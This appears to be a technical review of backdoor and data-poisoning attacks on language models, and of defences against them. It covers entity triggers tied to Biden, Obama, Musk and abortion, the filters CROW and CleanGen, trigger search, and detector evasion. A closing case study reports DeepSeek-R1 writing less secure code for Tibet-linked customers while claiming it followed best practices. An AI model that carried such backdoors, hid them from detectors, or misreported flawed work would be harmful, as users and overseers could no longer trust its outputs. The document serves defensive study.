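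These figures show how often the attack still worked after the filter had edited the prompt, not how often the filter detected the trigger. A filter can delete part of a trigger without disabling the backdoor. Raghuram and colleagues tested partial triggers on a small model they had poisoned with the phrase "Give your honest opinion." The full phrase worked on every short film review in the test. Without "opinion" it still worked on 90.7% of them, and without "honest" on 64.5%. The success rate of another trigger, "tell me seriously", fell from 99.2% to 20.9% when only "seriously" remained. ONION may therefore have found part of a trigger even when the attack still works.

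He et al. also tested two triggers that need no inserted sentence, the name "Obama" and the topic of sports. After fine-tuning on poisoned French data, GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o refused nearly every request with the trigger in the other languages tested. The paper describes these triggers as "much less easy to detect" than inserted ones, but its main results don't include a filter test on either.

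In the same passage, He et al. say that defenders can easily detect inserted triggers, although ONION had just failed to stop one. They support this with earlier work, which some of them co-wrote, on spurious correlations, which are misleading statistical links between words and labels. A method based on such links doesn't need the input to look odd, so it might also find a name. If nearly every training example about Obama ends in a refusal, his name is as strongly linked to refusals as an inserted sentence would be.

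The citation leads to an argument about entity triggers but a measurement of a different kind of trigger. The argument holds for filters that measure fluency, because they can't distinguish honest from poisoned questions about the same person. A useful experiment would therefore have to report how many honest and how many poisoned questions a filter flagged. But "basic anomaly detection" could also include counting names or checking responses, and the claim is much less certain for those methods.

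In the Obama experiment, all the poisoned examples were in French, but the trigger also worked in languages with other scripts. A developer who screened only the English part of the multilingual dataset, by counting names or reading samples, would have missed the poisoned examples.

### Rating the responses

Yan and colleagues ran a filter that checked the responses in training data with entity triggers. They expected a careful judge to notice that a poisoned response doesn't quite fit its question.

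The researchers had ChatGPT read each instruction and response in the dataset and rate the response's accuracy from 0 to 5. They then discarded every example that scored below a fixed threshold. They took the rating prompt and threshold from AlpaGasus, a method for choosing the best examples in Alpaca's training data, so they could apply the filter without knowing about the attack or its subject.

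Yan and colleagues report the size and poisoning rate of each filtered dataset. Multiplying the two gives the number of the original 520 poisoned examples that remained.

| Attack | Examples kept, of 52,002 | Poisoning rate after filtering | Poisoned examples left | Share of the poison left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, negative | 9,139 | 0.03% | 3 | 0.6% |
| Extra line of code | 9,142 | 0.07% | 6 | 1.2% |
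| OpenAI, positive | 9,148 | 0.13% | 12 | 2.3% |
| Joe Biden, negative | 9,170 | 0.15% | 14 | 2.7% |
| Abortion, negative | 9,199 | 0.70% | 64 | 12.3% |
| Abortion, positive | 9,217 | 0.90% | 83 | 16.0% |
| Joe Biden, positive | 9,260 | 1.14% | 106 | 20.4% |

The filter removed at least 79% of the poisoned examples in every case, but it also removed about 82% of the clean ones. Discarding the same share of the data at random would have left about 92 poisoned examples, give or take 17.

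By that standard, the filter worked very well against four of the attacks and somewhat against the one that used negative answers about abortion. It did no better than chance against the attacks that used positive answers about Biden or abortion. The positive examples about Biden passed the filter slightly more often than clean examples did, so the poisoning rate rose from 1% to 1.14%.

The filter is a weak way to discover an attack, even where it cleans the data well. In the negative Biden experiment, it discarded 42,832 examples, of which 506 (1.2%) were poisoned, hardly more than the 1% in the original data. A developer who sampled the discarded examples at random would mostly find ordinary ones that ChatGPT had rated poorly, with little sign of tampering.

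Yan and colleagues then trained models on the filtered data. For the four attacks with 14 or fewer surviving examples, the model behaved much like one that had never been poisoned. The other three attacks weakened but did not disappear.

Even positive steering for Biden weakened after filtering, although poison made up a larger share of the data. The number of poisoned examples had fallen from 520 to 106, and Souly and colleagues' results suggest that the number matters more than the share. The filtered dataset was also much smaller, so the model had fewer training steps to learn the slant.

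The 14 examples that survived filtering in the negative Biden dataset may also have been unusually mild. In an earlier experiment, 26 unfiltered examples were enough to make 26% of the model's answers negative. Probably only about 44% of the original 520 examples were negative. If the filter removed the most hostile ones first, the model would have learned little negativity from the rest.

### Why positive answers survived

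Praise of Biden may have escaped the filter because it differs little from a normal answer, but this doesn't explain the results for the other two subjects. Text-davinci-003 was positive about Biden 86.5% of the time without any hidden instruction, so an instruction to be positive changes little. The table compares the model's answers to the test questions with and without the hidden instruction. Text-davinci-003 also wrote the poisoned training answers, so the comparison gives a rough idea of how much those answers differed from normal ones.

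| Hidden instruction | Rise in answers with the intended tone | Fall in quality, on a scale of 1 to 10 | Poisoned examples left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative about OpenAI | 72.0 points | 2.4 | 3 |
| Negative about Biden | 43.5 points | 2.1 | 14 |
| Positive about OpenAI | 6.0 points | 1.1 | 12 |
| Negative about abortion | 22.5 points | 0.8 | 64 |
| Positive about abortion | 43.0 points | 0.6 | 83 |
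| Positive about Biden | 11.5 points | 0.6 | 106 |

The change in tone is a poor guide to how much poison survived the filter. Praise for OpenAI barely changed the tone, yet the filter removed nearly all of those examples. The positive instruction for abortion changed the tone a great deal, yet the filter treated those examples like clean ones. The fall in answer quality is a much better guide. The fewest examples survived from the slants that lowered quality most, and the most survived from those that lowered it least.

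This suggests that the filter detected bad answers rather than bias itself. Unrequested criticism often makes an answer worse by replacing the information the user wanted. Praise can do the same, as it apparently did in answers about OpenAI, but a warm answer about Biden's policies may still describe them accurately. The comparison is limited because GPT-4 graded the quality of the test answers while ChatGPT rated the training examples, and six attacks are too few to establish a general rule.

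A published example shows how an answer can be biased without seeming inaccurate. Asked what would follow if abortion became more accessible through telehealth services, the unpoisoned model listed better access and more personal care, while the negatively steered model listed medical complications, poorer care and rushed decisions. Their answers had sentiment scores of +3 and −3, but GPT-4 gave both 8 out of 10 for quality. The positively steered model's answer got a 9. Each answer lists things that could happen, so a judge checking for accuracy would find few false statements. The bias lies in which consequences are listed, and a reader would have to compare several answers to see it.

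The ratings of single answers are also noisy. When asked what data OpenAI uses to train its models, the negatively steered model gave an answer that criticized the data as often limited in scope. That answer received an 8, while the unpoisoned model's plain answer received a 7. The filter worked on average because hostile answers about OpenAI usually scored worse, but a developer couldn't reliably judge a single example by its rating.

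### What the filter costs

The filter discards some 42,800 examples to remove at most 517 poisoned ones. Yan and colleagues don't report how well the filtered models followed general instructions. Discarding so much of Alpaca may have done little harm, because a language model wrote all of its responses, many of them poor, and AlpaGasus was designed to train a better Alpaca on less data.

A company that had paid experts to write 50,000 careful responses would not want to lose four-fifths of them. If the judge rated those responses more highly, the same threshold would discard fewer, but it might keep more of the poisoned examples. Yan and colleagues tried only one threshold, so their results don't show how much protection a developer would lose by keeping half of the data.

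The filter also removes some of the clean examples that would dilute the poison. If Alpaca's seven original instructions about Biden survived at the same rate as other clean examples, only one would remain, compared with 106 poisoned ones in the positive Biden dataset. Almost everything the model learned about him during instruction tuning would still come from the poisoned examples.

In a footnote, Yan and colleagues mention the more drastic option of discarding all the responses and having a language model write new ones. If that model were trustworthy, this would remove the poison, whether hostile or flattering. The researchers did not test this because replacing the responses could greatly change the quality of the data. That objection is weaker when a model also wrote the original responses. The developer would still have to trust the new model, including on the subject under attack.

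Filtering the training data worked much better than a simpler defence, which left the data unchanged and added a sentence to each prompt asking for an accurate and unbiased answer. That sentence had almost no effect on the poisoned Alpaca's slant. With the poisoned gpt-3.5-turbo, it reduced negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12%, still far above the clean model's 0.5%. Yan and colleagues conclude that a developer may not be able to undo poisoned training just by changing the prompt.

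### Looking for examples the model fits badly

Another kind of filter uses the model's loss during training, which is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the response, given the instruction. A negative film review labelled "positive" contradicts most of a sentiment model's other training examples, so its loss should be high at first. Wan and colleagues tried removing high-loss examples in their work on poisoned instruction tuning, and found that defences of this sort gave only moderate protection and made the model less accurate.

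Defenders who screen examples by their loss have trouble choosing when to do it. Early in training, the model fits most examples badly, so a high loss doesn't mean much. Later, the model has learned the poisoned examples too, and their loss falls. Clean but difficult examples can also have a high loss throughout training, and filtering them out would remove useful training data.

A slanted answer about a politician may never have an unusually high loss, because it is fluent, on topic, and similar to what many people have written. Das and colleagues found that, before any poisoning, their model had lower perplexity, and so lower average loss per token, on negative answers about Biden than on positive ones. If other models are similar, a loss filter would be more likely to flag praise of Biden than criticism of him. ChatGPT's accuracy ratings had the opposite weakness, so the two methods might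 work well together. But the perplexities and the ratings come from different training answers, and neither study tested the combination.

### Counting words in each kind of response

Raghuram and colleagues' frequency defence searches for words that are unusually common in examples with one label, then tests each suspect word on the model. The detailed results for the trigger "Seriously" show why the test on the model is necessary.

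At a poisoning rate of 5%, "seriously" appeared 185 times in positive reviews and 11 times in negative ones. The next words in the ranking were "powerful", "portrait" and "solid". "Powerful" and "solid" rank high because people use them to praise films. Such a ranking will always include words that aren't triggers, so the defender inserts each of the top candidates into negative reviews and checks how often the model's classification changes. Inserting "seriously" changed 90.9% of the classifications, compared with 54.2% for "powerful" and 1.3% for "portrait".

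The method did much worse when the attacker mislabeled negative reviews as positive. This attack succeeded more than 95% of the time with only about 17 examples. With so few, the trigger ranked 639th among the candidates, so a defender would have to put hundreds of words through the second step to find it. Doubling the poisoning rate raised the trigger to 149th.

All of these triggers were words or phrases that the researchers inserted, and none was a name. How well the method works on a name depends largely on whether the name is a marker or the subject of the text. Wan and colleagues' attack with correctly labelled texts about James Bond is close to the case the method was built for, because the label was always "positive" and the name later changed how the model classified unrelated texts. Both steps should work there, as long as the defender counts pairs of words as well as single ones,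 a variation that Raghuram and colleagues suggest.

With slanted answers about Biden, the first step could still work. A developer would need to have the responses sorted by tone, and could then count the names in each group. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 2,500 of Alpaca's clean responses are negative in tone, and that 44% of the 520 poisoned answers are. The calculation then goes as follows:

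- Biden would be the subject of about 229 of the 2,729 negative responses, or 8.4%.
- He would be the subject of about 298 of the other 49,271 responses, or 0.6%.
- The ratio is almost 14, and its logarithm is 2.6, close to the 2.71 that made "seriously" stand out.

With 26 poisoned examples, the logarithm would still be about 2.3, but it would be based on only 11 negative responses. Many harmless words could reach that value by chance.

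A high score would also be ambiguous, because words such as "famine" and the names of dictators are probably more common in negative responses for good reason. The names of some living politicians might be as well, since even the unpoisoned Alpaca was often negative about Donald Trump. For a film-review model, the second step resolves this ambiguity, but inserting Biden's name into other text may not reveal a bias against him.

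Instead of the second step, a developer could have a trusted model answer the same questions about Biden and check whether its answers were much less negative than those in the data. This would take far less computation than having a model rewrite 52,000 responses, because the word counts would narrow the search to a few subjects. It would also expose positive slant, which the accuracy ratings missed, if the developer counted names among the positive responses too.

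How well any of this would work depends heavily on the payload. The Obama trigger used by He et al. led to refusals, which are easy to separate from other responses and out of place after an ordinary question about a former president. There would be no innocent explanation for Obama's name being so common among them. The poisoned answers used by Yan et al. were harder to detect because they were mild and relevant, and they expressed opinions that people really hold.

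## What can be found by examining the trained model

Many people who run a language model download the finished weights or rent access through a service and never see the training data. They can't screen that data, so they can only examine the model itself.

A defender examining a trained model may have any of three aims. Detection means deciding whether someone has poisoned the model. Trigger recovery means identifying the word, phrase or subject that sets off the payload. Removal means stopping the behaviour, even if the trigger is unknown. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. For example, retraining can erase a backdoor that nobody had noticed, and a method can identify a trigger without providing a way to disable it.

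### Removing a backdoor without finding it

CROW, a method developed by Min and colleagues, aims only to remove backdoors. At each layer of a language model, every token has a hidden state, a long list of numbers that the next layer revises. Min and colleagues start from the idea that these revisions are small and smooth in a clean model, while a trigger causes an abrupt change at some layer. CROW retrains the model to make abrupt changes less likely on any input.

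The method needs a measure of how much the hidden states change. For layer l and a text of T tokens, it is

$$L^{(l)}_{\text{cons}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(1-\cos\left(H^{(l)}_t,\,H^{(l-1)}_t\right)\right)$$

where H is the hidden state of token t. The cosine is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, so the loss is zero if the layer leaves the direction unchanged. CROW averages this loss over the layers.

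Training then repeats three steps on clean examples:

1. Run an example through the model and work out how each number in its input embeddings would have to move to make the consistency loss larger.
2. Move every one of those numbers by a small fixed amount, ε, in that direction. This disturbs the layers on purpose, as a stand-in for a trigger the defender doesn't know.
3. Run the disturbed example through the model and adjust the weights to reduce the total loss below.

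$$L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{LM}} + \alpha\, L^{\text{adv}}_{\text{cons}}$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss, which preserves the model's ability to write. The second is the consistency loss on the disturbed example, and α sets its weight. Min and colleagues used 100 clean examples from Alpaca, and each run took less than four minutes on one GPU.

The theoretical argument is that small disturbances compound from layer to layer. If each layer enlarged a disturbance by 10%, it would be 21 times as large after 32 layers. Training for consistency holds the growth factor near 1, so the disturbance a trigger causes stays small and can't redirect the answer.

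CROW reduced the success rate of the attack on Joe Biden from 38.09% to 0.58%, and that of the topic attack, adapted from Zhang and colleagues, from 89.10% to 3.52%. The models' helpfulness scores rose slightly in both cases. Min and colleagues did not report how ordinary fine-tuning on the same 100 examples would have affected these two attacks, but they did make that comparison for the fixed phrase "Discussing OpenAI". The table gives the percentage of triggered prompts that produced negative sentiment.

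| Model | No defence | Ordinary fine-tuning | CROW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 13.79 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama-2-13B | 81.68 | 51.82 | 0.76 |
| Mistral-7B | 72.73 | 20.12 | 0.88 |

Fine-tuning on 100 clean examples was enough to remove the backdoor from the smallest Llama without any consistency training, but CROW worked much better than fine-tuning on the other two models. Either result is possible for the Biden attack.

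α is hard to set in practice. Min and colleagues used 5.5 against slanted tone and 11 against refusals. CROW left one "BadMagic" refusal backdoor with a success rate of 19.63% until they raised α by 1, which brought the rate below 3%. They knew the trigger, so they could see that the first setting had failed. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't make that check, and setting α too high makes the model less helpful.

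### Whether a name disturbs the hidden states

Min and colleagues conclude from the two results that triggers based on meaning "introduce detectable hidden-state inconsistencies", which CROW "identifies and neutralizes". The experiment supports only the claim about neutralising, because CROW applies the same treatment to every model and does not determine whether the model had a backdoor.

One experiment measured hidden states directly, comparing a clean and a backdoored Llama-2-7B on prompts with and without a trigger. The backdoored model had clear disruptions in its early and middle layers. But the trigger was "BadMagic", a string with no meaning in the sentence. The paper reports no such measurement for "Biden", a name that appeared many times in the model's training data before the poisoning.

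A fall in attack success after consistency training could have other causes. The ordinary fine-tuning in CROW may have weakened the slant, or the consistency term may have made the model less responsive to its inputs in general. Some evidence for the second possibility comes from Min and colleagues, who applied CROW to a Llama-2-7B with no backdoor. The success rate of automatically generated jailbreaks fell from 63% to 29% at the highest α. Those jailbreaks are strange strings and might disturb the hidden states too, but the result shows that CROW can suppress a behaviour that nobody planted.

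The theory also fits an entity trigger poorly, because it treats the trigger as a small disturbance added to an otherwise normal input. For "BadMagic", the disturbance is the difference between the sentence with and without the string. A question about Biden has no version without him, so it's unclear what the disturbance would be.

A direct test would run the same questions about Biden through a poisoned model and a model whose training data paired the same prompts with honest answers, then compare the changes between layers. Questions about other politicians would show whether any difference was specific to him. Min and colleagues say they did not test CROW against attackers who know about it and adapt.

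### A second test of CROW

Das and colleagues applied CROW to their own slanted models, using its developers' released code and settings, and got a very different result. The table shows the average negativity grade before and after CROW for models poisoned with VPI. The unattacked model scored 0.13.

| Subject | 5% poison | 33% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joe Biden | 0.45 → 0.40 | 0.40 → 0.41 | 0.39 → 0.39 | 0.44 → 0.49 |
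| OpenAI | 0.51 → 0.40 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.47 → 0.54 | 0.49 → 0.58 |
| Abortion | 0.25 → 0.18 | 0.20 → 0.24 | 0.21 → 0.30 | 0.24 → 0.32 |

The grade fell only at the lowest poisoning rate, where it was still higher than the unattacked model's. In eight of the twelve cases, the answers were more negative after the defence than before.

The studies' different measures can't explain their disagreement. If CROW had returned the models to normal, the grades from any sensible judge would have fallen to about 0.13. A possible explanation is the poisoning rate, which was 1% in Min and colleagues' study and at least 5% here. The slanted answers may also have differed in strength. The experiments differ too much to show which condition matters.

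The entity trigger doesn't seem to explain why VPI withstood CROW, because Das and colleagues' plain fine-tuning attack also uses the subject as its trigger. With all of the training data poisoned, that attack received grades of 0.44 for Biden and 0.58 for OpenAI, at least as strong as VPI, yet CROW reduced them to 0.13 and 0.10. The main known difference is that GPT-4 wrote VPI's slanted answers, while Llama wrote those for the plain attack. The form of the answers also mattered. When each poisoned response gave an ordinary answer followed by a slanted one, and 5% of the training data was poisoned, CROW cut the abortion grade from 0.52 to 0.15 but the Biden grade only from 0.53 to 0.45.

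CROW also made the models less capable. Accuracy on MMLU, the general exam, fell from 46% to about 40% for the models that VPI had turned negative, and from 43% to 32% for those that plain fine-tuning had turned negative. Das and colleagues don't report the effect of CROW on an unattacked model, so it's uncertain how much of this loss comes from removing a backdoor and how much from CROW itself.

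They conclude overall that defences can mitigate these backdoors, but note that CROW can be fairly ineffective against VPI. VPI is the worrying case for an owner who wants to remove an unknown slant. A routine test would reveal the loss of ability through the exam score, but not that the model still disparaged Biden.

Deleting weights is another way to try to remove a backdoor. Hughes and colleagues tried it on their backdoored models, hoping that a backdoor occupies a small part of the network while general ability is spread widely. This worked to some extent for backdoors that stop a model refusing harmful requests. Removing half of the attention heads, components that move information between tokens, cut the success rate from about 21% to about 10%, and the model kept about three-quarters of its exam score. Backdoors that slant a model's tone were harder to separate from general ability.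 Removing half of the components reduced the success rate from 46% to about 26%, but the exam score fell from 58% to about 44%. When 90% were removed, the exam score dropped to the level of guessing and the measured success rate rose to between 61% and 81%, possibly only because a judge rated the broken model's output as gloomy.

### Correcting answers as the model writes them

A defender can also change the model's output instead of its weights. CleanGen, the other defence in Das and colleagues' study, runs a trusted model alongside the suspect one and compares the probabilities they assign to each next token. If the suspect model gives a token a far higher probability than the trusted model does, CleanGen replaces it with a token from the trusted model.

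This defense worked much better than CROW against VPI. At a 5% poisoning rate, the grade for Biden fell from 0.45 to 0.12, and the grades for all three subjects ended between 0.11 and 0.15 at every poisoning rate. The exam score stayed at 46%. Das and colleagues say the main drawback is having to hold two models in memory.

A more basic limitation is that the trusted model in these tests was the original Llama from which the poisoned model was made. CleanGen falls back on the trusted model whenever the two disagree, so its answers resemble the original's. A defender who has a clean model of the same quality could use that model instead. CleanGen is more useful when the suspect model has gained a skill from fine-tuning that the trusted model lacks, but Das and colleagues didn't test whether CleanGen would preserve such a skill.

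CleanGen is also less reliable against refusals. In Min and colleagues' tests on Llama-2-7B, it completely removed negative sentiment for all five kinds of inserted trigger. But the "Discussing OpenAI" refusal attack still succeeded 67% of the time after CleanGen, compared with 0.5% after CROW. A clean chat model also refuses some requests, so the opening words of a refusal may not be suspicious enough for CleanGen to replace.

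The simplest intervention is to add a sentence asking for an unbiased answer. When Yan and colleagues tried this, it cut the poisoned gpt-3.5-turbo's negative answers about Biden from 29% to 12% but barely affected the poisoned Alpaca. The effect may be larger in gpt-3.5-turbo because it follows instructions better. If so, the sentence might be more useful for detection than for removal. A defender could ask the same questions with and without it and look for subjects on which the tone changes sharply. This test would miss a poisoned model like Alpaca, whose tone hardly changes.

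### Searching for the trigger

ToxScreen, the collection of about 800 backdoored models, tests trigger recovery. Hughes and colleagues assume that the defender has the weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to look for, but has no training data and no trusted model for comparison, and can't be sure that the model is poisoned.

One approach uses the model's gradients to search for the trigger. Starting from an arbitrary string, an algorithm repeatedly swaps tokens to make the unwanted behaviour more likely. Hughes and colleagues tried three versions, and none recovered the planted trigger. They found other strings that jailbreak the model, much as they would have on a model with no backdoor, because the search does not favour the attacker's trigger over any other string that works.

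A plain search by Hughes and colleagues did better. They took about 24,000 random tokens from the model's vocabulary, added the planted trigger, inserted each candidate into about 150 test prompts, and ranked the candidates by attack success rate. The trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

Hughes and colleagues say that this search recovers the trigger wherever the backdoor is effective. That is true only if "effective" means that the trigger clearly outperforms random tokens. In one refusal test on the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the typical random token had a success rate of 53%. On a Qwen model that classified prompts as safe or unsafe, the trigger ranked first, but 97% of random candidates also changed the label, so the ranking was uninformative. In another Qwen test, the trigger ranked 345th.

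To separate planted triggers from accidental jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues added a measurement from inside the model. It estimates how strongly the unwanted behaviour depends on the input and the weights together, a quantity they call σ₁. When a model refuses a request, its refusal mechanism is active and σ₁ is high. A planted trigger bypasses that mechanism, so σ₁ falls. For a candidate c, they compute

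$$\rho(c)=\frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt without } c)}$$

Keeping only candidates with a ratio of 0.80 or less removed most of the accidental jailbreaks and kept nearly all the planted triggers. But the formula requires the same prompt without the candidate, and a question about Elon Musk has no such version.

### What the search implies for names

In these tests, Hughes and colleagues always included the right answer among the candidates so they could measure how well the ranking worked. That is a fair test of ranking, but a real defender faces a harder problem. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a random sample of 24,000 would include any particular one less than a fifth of the time. A defender could test the whole vocabulary, but that would take more computation, and even the smaller search requires about 3.6 million answers per model. Testing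 every token would still miss a phrase that works only as a whole. Hughes and colleagues also inserted the candidates at the position used in training, which a real defender would have to guess.

A defender can't test every possible five-token trigger phrase, but can test a list of a few thousand names that covers heads of government, members of a legislature and the largest companies. The defender still has to think of including the target, which is easy for a president but much harder for a candidate in a local election, a small company's product or a journalist. Topics are harder to test than names because they have no natural list and people refer to them in many ways.

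Testing a model with an incomplete list of names would be more useful if similar names also triggered the backdoor. Hughes and colleagues trained some models to drop their refusals when a prompt contained phrases such as "President Biden" or "POTUS Joe". In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also triggered the backdoor, with success rates of up to 97%. A defender who had tested only Trump's name would have found that something was wrong, but not whom the attacker had chosen.

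It would be risky to count on a backdoor trained on one politician's name also responding to others. In Hughes and colleagues' models, the names were markers inserted into unrelated harmful requests. Yan and colleagues instead poisoned Alpaca with slanted answers to questions about Biden himself, and its answers about Trump and Kamala Harris hardly changed. The training data may explain the difference. Hughes and colleagues' clean examples contained the harmful requests with no politician's name added, so nothing taught the model to distinguish Biden from Obama.

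The case for recovery is weakest for the models that disparage Musk, which are the actual test of an entity trigger. The recovery ranks that Hughes and colleagues discuss are for backdoors that affect refusals and safety labels. They call the Musk attack the stealthiest in the collection and describe it as invisible to token-level search and to any defender who doesn't already suspect the target. The search's judge for this attack rates negativity towards the targeted person, so whoever sets up the judge must supply the name that the search is meant to find.

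One sign of tampering didn't depend on knowing the name. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods, shifted by up to 10% in models with a slanted tone or a slant against Musk, while scores on three other general tests changed little. Slanting raised the TruthfulQA score, and suppressing refusals lowered it. Hughes and colleagues suggest that defenders could monitor this score. But they measured the shift against a clean model trained in the same way, which they assume the defender doesn't have. Without one, an unusual score could come from any difference in training.

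### Reading a trigger from the weights

Khilar looks for the trigger without running the suspect model. Fine-tuning that trains a model to respond to a particular word should change the early parts of the network that process that word. The defender subtracts the weights of a trusted reference model from those of the suspect, then scores each token in the vocabulary by how strongly this difference acts on the token's internal representation. The raw score for token k is the average size of ΔW x(k) over the matrices that receive x(k), where ΔW is the change in a weight matrix and x(k) is the token's representation at that layer.

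The raw score is almost useless by itself because all fine-tunes of the same model tend to affect the same tokens. Raw scores from two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compares each token's score, σ(k), with its average μ(k) and standard deviation s(k) across pairs of clean fine-tunes:

$$z(k)=\frac{\sigma(k)-\mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

The method ranks tokens by their highest z across the early layers and returns the top one. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 candidates. Khilar fixed the procedure before testing it on new triggers. It returned part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. It also succeeded on all six in a third model, but Khilar reports those results separately because that model had learned its basic task poorly.

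All of Khilar's triggers were phrases inserted into the prompt, mostly at the start and in one design at the end. None was a person, company or topic that the prompt was about. The backdoor always made the model agree with a user's wrong answer to a question about capital cities. The largest model had half a billion parameters, and the trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. The method also needs the original base model and about five clean fine-tunes of it, which an ordinary user is unlikely to have.

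It is not known whether the method would find a name. Training on 520 questions about Biden exposes a model to his name unusually often, so the name might score highly whether the answers were hostile or honest. Khilar's experiments offer some reassurance, because the method picked out the trigger even though the training data also contained decoy phrases that shared words with it but came with honest answers. But those phrases had no meaning for the task, so the payload was the only thing to learn from them, whereas a name comes with a lot of ordinary content. The right test would compare a model trained on slanted answers about Biden with one trained on honest answers to the same questions.

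Khilar also shows that a method that recovers the trigger may not reveal how to remove the backdoor. Restoring every weight the method had examined to its original value left the backdoor working 97% of the time. Those weights carry a trace of the trigger, but they are at most part of what makes it work. In one model, the trace remained after the backdoor had stopped working.

An attacker who trained the model to keep the score low defeated the method without weakening the backdoor. This attack requires control of the training run, which a dishonest model builder has but an outsider who can only add examples to someone else's dataset doesn't.

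### Comparing answers about many names

The simplest audit needs no access to the weights. The defender draws up groups of comparable subjects, such as recent presidents or large AI companies, and asks both the suspect model and a reference model the same open questions about each subject. A judge then rates the tone of every answer.

Let N(e) be the share of negative answers about subject e. The quantity to examine is how far the suspect model departs from the reference on that subject, compared with its usual departure on similar ones:

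$$d(e)=N_{\text{suspect}}(e)-N_{\text{ref}}(e), \qquad D(e)=d(e)-\operatorname{median}_{c}\,d(c)$$

where c runs over the matched subjects. Subtracting the median allows for a suspect model that is simply blunter than the reference about everyone. An average would be less suitable, because one heavily slanted name would make all the others in its group look unusually favoured.

In Yan and colleagues' results for the Alpaca model poisoned against Biden, d is 44.5 points for Biden and only half a point for Trump, even though the rates of negative answers about them are fairly similar, at 44.5% and 36.0%. The test questions weren't identical for the two men, but a gap that large would probably remain if the questions were more closely matched.

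A first pass with 1,000 names, 20 questions each and two models needs 40,000 answers, about a ninetieth of the number in the token search. A slant like the one against Biden would produce about nine negative answers out of 20, compared with none from the reference model. A slant against someone whom the clean model already criticises a third of the time would be much harder to see. Even with 200 questions, a rise of ten percentage points for such a person is only about twice the standard error. If the clean model criticised all 1,000 people about that often, around 20 of them would show a rise that large by chance, so the defender would have to retest the flagged names with new questions.

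The audit also depends on a suitable reference model. A model from another developer has its own tendencies when discussing particular people, and a gap between two models doesn't show which of them is unusual. Several references would help, provided they weren't all trained on the same public dataset, because a slant shared by all the models would not show up in the comparison. For a fine-tuned model from a sharing platform, the best reference is often the model it was built from, if that is available and trustworthy.

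The judge must recognise praise as well as criticism and count refusals separately. The questions should leave room for opinion and make sense for every name in the group, which rules out asking whom someone served under as vice president. Comparable people are also easier to find than comparable issues. Yan and colleagues' unpoisoned model was negative about euthanasia 7.3% of the time and about capital punishment 33.0% of the time, so neither is an obvious comparison for abortion.

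## Behaviour tied to names in deployed models, and the difficulty of proving intent

Comparing a model's answers about matched names can show that it treats one of them differently, but not why. In a laboratory the cause is clear because the experimenters planted the backdoor. Outsiders who examine a released model can't be sure of the cause, but unlike the experimenters, they can learn how much a model's behaviour depends on names when there is no known attacker.

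Studies of released models have found plenty of behaviour tied to names. The studies that have attracted the most attention concern Chinese models, and as of October 2026 none of these reports tracing the behaviour to poisoned instruction data. Some deployed model could still contain a planted entity backdoor, because users may not notice a mild slant and a developer who found poison in its own data might keep quiet about it. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, from July 2026, says that no solid evidence has ever supported officials' fear of hidden backdoors in Chinese models. But those officials were worried about backdoors that steal users' information, rather than ones that slant answers.

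### Insecure code from DeepSeek-R1

The best-documented case is in CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). CrowdStrike sells security products and advertises one at the end of the report. Its researchers tested DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. They ran the published weights directly, so any filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not have affected the results.

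The researchers wrote 50 coding tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. Before each task came a system prompt, a standing instruction telling the model it was a code-generating assistant. The researchers varied this prompt by adding a customer, a place or both, as in "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They tried 121 variations with every task, five times each, for 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model graded the security of each program from 1 to 5. Compared with a person's grades for 85 of the programs, the grading model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code.

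DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable programs 19% of the time when the prompt mentioned no customer or place, and 27.2% of the time when the prompt said the program was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike describes the effect as an increase of "up to 50%", which is a relative figure. The absolute rise in this case was 8.2 percentage points.

Each variation produced 250 programs, and 27.2% is exactly 68 of them. If the baseline also comes from 250 programs, the standard error of the difference is

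$$\sqrt{\frac{0.19\times 0.81}{250}+\frac{0.272\times 0.728}{250}}\approx 0.038$$

The rise is therefore a little over two standard errors. That would be fairly good evidence if the researchers had planned only this comparison, but they had 120 variations to compare with the baseline, and chance alone would make about three of them differ this much. This calculation is rough because it treats repeated runs of one task as independent. CrowdStrike also reports that mentioning Tibet, Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, made the code significantly less secure. If that result combines many variations, it is stronger evidence, but the company publishes neither the separate rates nor the statistical test.

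The comparison with other models is also incomplete, because the researchers give baseline rates for two Western models but don't say how often those models wrote vulnerable code for customers in Tibet. If the Western models also did so more often than at baseline, the explanation would have to be something they share with DeepSeek-R1.

In one example, the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 for code to process PayPal payments. It wrote secure code when the prompt named no customer. When the customer was a financial institution in Tibet, it wrote passwords or similar secrets directly into the program, handled users' data unsafely and produced invalid PHP, but said the code followed "PayPal's best practices". In a later test, the researchers repeatedly asked for a website for a Uyghur group, and every version had severe flaws, while versions for a football fan club had milder ones.

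These names are markers rather than entity triggers, because deleting "based in Tibet" leaves the coding task unchanged and the payload is unrelated to Tibet.

DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, which the Western models almost always accepted. In its written reasoning, it sometimes described the group as sensitive and mentioned possible policies, then set out a detailed plan for the program, but the final answer was a one-line refusal. The researchers had added no filter, so the refusal must have come from the weights.

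CrowdStrike says it does not have enough information to determine what caused the insecure code, but thinks it is unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write it. Chinese law requires AI services to "adhere to core socialist values", so DeepSeek may have trained its models to treat some subjects unfavourably. The researchers suggest that this training had an unintended side effect called emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow behaviour makes it behave badly in other areas.

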